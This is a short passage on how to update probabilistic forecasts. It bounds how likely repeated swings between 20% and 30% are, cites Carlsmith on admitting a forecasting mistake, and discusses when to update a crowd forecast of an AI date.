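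Expecting a forecast to swing back and forth is harder to defend. A third reader considered someone who expects their forecast to go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. From 20%, the chance of reaching 30% is at most two in three, and from 30%, the chance of falling back to 20% is at most seven in eight. Ten round trips should therefore have a probability below 0.5%.

Carlsmith doesn't want people to defend old numbers just to be consistent. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable should admit the mistake and change her forecast. She probably never planned carefully how she would update the old number.

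A reader who expects the community's date in a crowd forecast to change because of evidence she already has should update her own forecast now. She can keep her view of AI if she expects the change only because forecasters will update old entries or because time will pass. FutureSearch treats even a hunch about the next update as a reason to update now, but such hunches can easily be wrong. At the end of 2025, a forecaster who expected the recent run of later dates to continue would have moved her own date later, which was the wrong direction.
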